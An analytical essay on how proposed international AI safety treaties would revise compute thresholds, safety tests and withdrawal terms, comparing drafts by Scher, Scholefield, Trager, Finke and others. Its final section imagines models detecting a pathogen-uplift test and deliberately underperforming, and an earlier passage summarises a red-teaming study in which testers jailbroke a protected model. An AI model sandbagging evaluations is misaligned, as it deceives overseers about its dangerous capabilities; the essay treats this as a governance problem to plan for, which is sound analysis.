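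Some treaties, including the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, require a withdrawing state to explain which extraordinary events justify its departure. Governments still disagree about whether North Korea's withdrawal from that treaty was valid. An AI treaty could add that a council decision taken under the agreed procedure does not count as an extraordinary event. A government determined to leave would find another reason, but it would have to defend that reason in public. Withdrawal also does not excuse earlier breaches, so a developer's home government would remain responsible for a model it had already allowed onto the market in violation of the rules.

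## How proposed AI agreements handle revision

Researchers have published several drafts and outlines of an AI safety agreement since 2023. No government has adopted any of them, and most focus more on the limits states should accept than on who may change those limits later. Governments have adopted one AI treaty, the Council of Europe's convention, which seldom needs updates because it contains hardly any technical detail.

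### The Council of Europe's convention

In 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, adopted a framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. According to Scholefield and colleagues, it is the first legally binding international treaty on AI. Each party must assess and reduce the risks that AI poses to those three things, but chooses its own methods. The convention has no compute threshold or list of tests, so its text does not go out of date when a test is found to have stopped working. This also means that one government has little ground for complaint if another keeps relying on that test.

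Changing the convention itself is slow. The Committee of Ministers, which represents the organisation's member governments, has to approve an amendment, and every party then has to accept it before it binds anyone.

A framework convention starts with general duties and leaves the details to later agreements, called protocols. José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas recommend this form for AI because states can make firm commitments where they agree and looser ones where they don't. They recognise that it could be too broad to achieve much, so they would list the protocols at the start, with a timetable for negotiating each one. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues name nine possible protocols in another proposal.

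Each protocol to a framework convention would normally need its own ratifications, so this form only postpones the delay. The Montreal Protocol, itself a protocol to a framework convention, avoids the problem because it includes a power to make adjustments. An AI framework convention would need a similar power in at least one of its protocols.

### A halt that two governments control

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed draft. It comes from MIRI, an institute that favours halting advanced AI development, and has fifteen articles with commentary. It would stop work towards superintelligence, defined there as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

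Scher and colleagues want a halt because they do not think anyone could regulate such systems safely. They write that "Nobody knows how to align advanced AIs to human values", and they include regulators and international standards bodies. If they are right, updating safety tests faster would achieve little, since no available test could show that a superintelligent model was safe. Governments would mostly need to revise the limit on model size. The argument is weaker for someone who expects assessors to learn to judge safety cases within a few years. They would answer that experts disagree about how hard the problem is, and that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is unacceptable.

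The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ needs written approval from an American inspector and a Chinese inspector at the site, and may use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs need no permission. For models that predate the agreement, the draft caps further training at 10²³ operations.

Parties must also keep any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a monitored facility. By the draft's estimate, 16 H100s would take about a week to complete a run of 10²² operations. At that rate, they would need almost two years to reach 10²⁴, so a hidden cluster just under the limit would be of little use for breaking the ban.

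An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, governs the agreement. A technical body led by a director-general sits below the council. Their powers of revision depend on what they want to change.

| What changes | Who makes the change | What it needs | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds, the chip limit or the boundaries of banned research, in an emergency | The director-general | A security risk from waiting | Immediately, for thirty days |
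| The same emergency change, after thirty days | The Executive Council | Agreement of every council member | It continues without a break |
| Technical definitions, inspection methods and the list of techniques | The technical body | No veto from a council member | The draft sets no timetable |
| The articles of the agreement | The Executive Council | Agreement of every council member | As soon as the members agree |

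Scher and colleagues defend this concentration of power by arguing that an agreement is easier to adapt if few parties must approve changes. Many of their numbers are best guesses, and they expect a real treaty to put such details outside the main text.

### What happens on the thirty-first day

The emergency power is the fastest way to revise a limit in any of the proposals. Suppose the technical body learns on 1 March that a new training method produces much more capable models with the same computation. The director-general can lower the ban's threshold from 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²³ operations that day. But if either the United States or China withholds approval, the threshold returns to 10²⁴ on 31 March, even if the danger is unchanged. The draft does not specify whether the director-general may then issue the same order again.

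On the most natural reading, ordinary technical changes have the opposite default and stand unless a council member vetoes them. A routine correction can therefore outlast a disagreement between the two governments, but an urgent one cannot. It would be safer to let an emergency restriction continue until the council agreed to lift it. However, the two governments might refuse to give one official that much power. They may accept only a longer emergency period, with a duty to publish reasons for rejecting the change.

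The draft's list of permitted techniques is also different from anything in current AI law. Developers could choose any method on the list but could not use others. The technical body would have to add a safer training method to the list before developers could legally use it for larger runs, and a listed method found to be dangerous would stay legal until somebody removed it.

The emergency power does not cover this list. The technical body could still pause a run, or a whole class of runs, if monitoring showed worrying abilities or behaviour, and either inspector could refuse to approve new runs. In practice, one government can stop a training run in a day but needs the other's cooperation to change the rules. This is sensible for a halt, though either government could also use its inspector to delay a rival's harmless project.

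Efficiency gains would weaken a fixed threshold, and the draft deals with this partly by restricting research into more efficient training. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the Transformer, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress, and no review schedule could anticipate a jump like that. The technical body would also test models trained within the limits, mainly to check whether they were becoming more capable despite the research restrictions.

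### The other parties' place in the agreement

Amendments to this agreement take effect for every party once the council's members agree, unlike ordinary treaty amendments. Other states may recommend changes and attend a review conference every three years, but they have no vote unless they gain a council seat.

The Netherlands, whose companies make much of the world's chip manufacturing equipment, would agree in advance to whatever the United States and China later decided about that equipment. It could leave the agreement with twelve months' notice, but first it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making machines. After leaving, it could still face "protective actions", up to and including military strikes, if there were credible evidence that it was working towards superintelligence.

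The council can expand, and Scher and colleagues expect that states with special influence over AI might join. Each new member would have a veto, so expansion would make the agreement harder to revise, though more acceptable to others. They plausibly justify the imbalance by arguing that no agreement could work without the two leading powers, but it is less clear why dozens of parliaments would ratify it on those terms.

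### Safety institutes that set the threshold

Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional AI safety treaty that would let companies build large models if assessors are satisfied. Government AI safety institutes would set the compute threshold above which models are assessed, decide how to calculate it and revise it as methods improve. They could also supplement the threshold with other measures. Public assessors with deep access would examine each model above the threshold during development, at intervals the institutes approve. Accredited private auditors could check the developer's security and management.

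The institutes could also demand a safety case showing that risks stayed below a numerical limit. The American nuclear regulator, for example, aims to keep a reactor's chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 per year. Nuclear engineers can support such a figure with decades of data on pumps and valves. An AI developer would have far less evidence, so its number might look more precise than that evidence justifies.

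The main attraction of this design is that technical experts could change the threshold without waiting for a conference of governments. Among other proposals, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would have the parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to review their limit, while Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggest revising thresholds as often as every couple of months. If training became ten times more efficient each year, a limit would be out of date by a factor of ten by the next annual meeting, but by a factor of only about 1.5 after two months.

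The EU's AI Act, President Biden's executive order and a vetoed California bill all left later revisions of their thresholds to a public agency. Each of those agencies works for a single government, whereas the proposed treaty would rely on a network of institutes that work for several. The proposal has no voting rule or deadline, so if the British institute wanted a lower threshold and the American one did not, the treaty would not settle which threshold applied.

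Its standard for stopping a model also has a gap. The institutes "should be convinced" that a model poses no unacceptable risk, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. But states have to pause development when the institutes "determine" that the risk is unacceptable, which puts the burden on the institutes. If an institute is unconvinced but cannot prove any danger, which is probably the most common case, neither rule covers the situation unless the treaty requires the institute to refuse approval.

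The institutes would probably also have to accept one another's results. Deep testing requires security clearance and access to secrets, which a developer's home institute is much more likely to have. A foreign institute might suspect that a test no longer worked but be unable to repeat it.

### Certified states and closed markets

In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose an International AI Organization, modelled mainly on aviation and shipping. It would certify states, and each state would regulate its own companies. To be certified, a state would need laws that met the international minimum and a regulator able to enforce them. The regulator's tasks would include licensing the development of large models, the companies that trained them and the data centres they used. The proposal covers only civilian AI because Trager and colleagues expect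 agreement on military systems to take longer.

Certified states would penalise uncertified ones through trade. They would refuse goods whose supply chains involved AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to sell those states advanced chips. Trager and colleagues suggest making these restrictions a condition of certification, so that each member writes them into its own law. Sanctions usually fail because no state wants to be the first to impose them, but these would apply automatically, and governments would have to coordinate to lift them. If a very large market left the system, however, others might follow.

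This arrangement gives states a strong reason to adopt revised standards, since they could lose their certificate if they fall behind. Each revision would also put certified states out of compliance until they changed their own rules, so each new standard would need to allow a realistic period for states to comply. The organisation would probably never withdraw a certificate from the United States or China, even if the rules allowed it.

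Trager and colleagues call rapid updating essential but leave open how the organisation would vote. They discuss weighted votes, permanent seats and consensus. They also point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose board reserves seats for the ten countries it judges most advanced in nuclear technology. A similar rule for AI would let the balance of power on the board change as countries advanced or fell behind. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, divides its members into environmental, social and economic chambers with equal votes. A similar structure for AI would restrain industry, but leading AI states might not accept being outvoted.

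The people who write the standards also need to know what the newest methods can do, and a government may refuse to share this with an organisation whose staff include a rival's nationals. This problem is limited because a regulator that knows how much computation a model used and how well it scores can estimate the gain in efficiency without seeing the method. For more sensitive matters, a state could recommend a new standard and keep the technical reason to itself, much as governments have given the nuclear agency intelligence without revealing their sources.

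Trager and colleagues concede that unexplained advice may persuade fewer people. If the United States asked to lower the threshold but withheld its evidence, the request would look to China like an attempt to protect American companies. The United States would be equally suspicious of such a request from China.

### Conditions for loosening the limits

A party to any of these agreements will want to know when the restrictions can end. Finke examined eight international agreements, or groups of related ones, on weapons and the environment and found that none specified conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had succeeded. They mostly covered early withdrawal by individual states.

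Finke grades seven options on four criteria: how accurately they track the real risk, how easily parties can verify them, how much freedom states keep (sovereignty), and how well similar conditions have worked before (precedent).

| Condition for loosening the limits | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition in the text | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
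| A fixed end date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that the parties specify later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

Some of these grades seem too high. Incidents score high for verifiability, although Finke notes that people may dispute whether the AI system, its user or its maker caused the harm. One database lists 370 AI incidents in 2025, with 211 attributed to malicious actors. If governments agreed to loosen limits only after a period without incidents, someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause incidents deliberately. Such a period under strict limits is also weak evidence of what would happen without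 them.

Progress in safety is the most accurate condition for loosening a treaty's cap, but an experiment that Finke describes shows how a single result can mislead. Andy Zou and colleagues paid testers to try to make a protected model produce harmful output. After a combined 3,000 hours or so, many testers had succeeded on some of the ten test cases, but none had succeeded on all of them. The researchers then opened the challenge to the public, and within five days several people had succeeded on all ten. If treaty members had loosened the cap because of the first trial, they would have relied on evidence that public testing soon overturned.

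Finke recommends starting with a five-year agreement. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the compute cap. The conditions would cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption, and would need the parties' approval. If the parties could not agree by the end of the five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or terminate it.

The parties would set the final conditions after seeing how the limits worked, and would not have to accept the organisation's first attempt. But if they deadlocked, the limits would end on a set date, which, as with any sunset clause, favours whoever wants them to end. This is an odd result for a design that ranks accuracy above the other criteria, because Finke grades ending on a date low for accuracy. One variation would let a chosen group of parties approve the conditions, so fewer governments could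 cause a deadlock.

Scher and colleagues prefer an agreement of unlimited duration. They would consider lifting the restrictions after several years of proven success in alignment research, a consensus that the methods worked, strong controls on misuse and a cautious global AI project. Under their draft, the restrictions stay in place if the parties deadlock. That is safer if ending them too early could not be undone, but a government that doubted the danger would be much more willing to sign a five-year agreement.

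### The case for voluntary standards

Some researchers think all these designs are premature. Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick, quoted by Scholefield and colleagues, cite "geopolitical and economic competition" and the "painstaking process" of negotiating and ratifying agreements. They expect near-term progress to come from "nonbinding agreements", "declarations of principles" and the "promotion of norms". Different groups of states would join different initiatives, as they have on climate change, and binding agreements might follow. Huw Roberts and colleagues take a similar view and suggest that an expert body could informally identify goals that the existing organisations share.

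Voluntary standards suit a fast-changing subject because experts can replace them without any parliament's approval. Important international institutions can also operate without a treaty. Trager and colleagues note that governments did not use one to create ICANN, the private body that manages internet domain names, or the International Organization for Standardization. The certification scheme they propose might not need a treaty either, because states could enforce it through import laws.

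The sceptics can also cite *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, a broad 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues. The main exceptions were treaties on trade and finance, and agreements with enforcement mechanisms also did better. These findings are a reason to doubt treaties without enforcement, but they do not favour voluntary standards, which usually have even less. A company that expected to fail a better test would have a strong reason not to adopt it voluntarily.

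Several lawyers have recently argued for binding rules. Koh and Walton (2026) argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* that warnings from the heads of technology companies demand urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Martin and Kelly (2026) go further in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, calling mutual restraint the rational choice for both the United States and China. Their sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), maintains that governments can constrain the most advanced AI in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits.

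Even if restraint is rational for both countries, they may still disagree over revisions. Each might accept a cap of 10²⁴ operations because the other did, but a later change could hurt one side more. For example, if American developers had more chips and Chinese developers had learned to train with fewer, lowering the cap would hurt the Americans more, while tightening the rules on efficient methods would hurt the Chinese more. Negotiators could reduce this problem by revising both limits together, so that neither government has to concede alone.

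Governments have done little so far to build shared safety standards for both countries. The closest they have come is the UN rules on driverless vehicles, which both countries endorsed without being bound by them. A shared set of tests that each country applies at home therefore looks more attainable in the near future than a council that could bind them both.

### When a widely used test fails

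Suppose that in 2028 most leading developers rely on one test of whether a model could help an amateur make a pathogen. Forty models are on the market partly because they passed it. On 1 March, two laboratories show that models detect the test and deliberately underperform on it.

| Design | Who acts first | Earliest binding change | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Each government, for its own companies | None at international level | Any party can block an amendment |
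| Scher and colleagues | The technical body | The same day, for an emergency cut in the threshold | The United States or China, after thirty days at the latest |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Probably the developer's home institute | When the institutes find the risk unacceptable | Unclear, as there is no voting rule |
| Trager and colleagues | National regulators, then the organisation's board | When the board revises the standard and states apply it | Depends on the board's voting rule |
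| Finke | The new organisation | Before the next increase in the cap | Parties that reject the revised condition |
| Voluntary standards | Developers and testing institutes | None | Nobody, but any developer can ignore the change |

The failure would do the least damage under the halt proposed by Scher and colleagues, where tests inform the thresholds and the technical body chooses its own methods. The body could drop the test immediately unless a council member objected. It would then have to consider whether the bad results had kept the threshold too high. Lowering the threshold would stop new training runs but would not affect the forty models already in use.

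The conditional treaty handles this case less well, because the two laboratories have shown only that the test is unreliable, not that any of the forty models is dangerous. An institute could demand a new safety case, but under the treaty's present wording it might have to prove an unacceptable risk before a government had to pause anything.

Under the certification scheme, a strict national regulator could suspend its own country's models immediately, while a lax one could wait for the organisation to change the minimum standard, then for the compliance period to end, and then for the next review of its certificate. Other states could close their markets sooner under their own laws, but they would be acting outside the scheme.

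In Finke's design, the effect of discovering that a test is unreliable depends mostly on timing. If the parties had not yet raised the cap, the organisation could propose a condition for raising it that does not use the test. If they had already raised it because of good test results, they would need to lower it again, but the proposal describes only increases. An agreement of this kind should let the parties restore the previous cap when the evidence for raising it no longer holds.

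None of the drafts sets a deadline for re-examining models that passed a discredited test. A short clause could set one: "An approval that relied on a withdrawn test expires after ninety days unless the developer has shown by other evidence that the model is safe." If forty models were affected, the few qualified assessors could not review them all in ninety days. They would have to start with the most capable models, and some developers would lose their approvals because nobody had reviewed their evidence in time.
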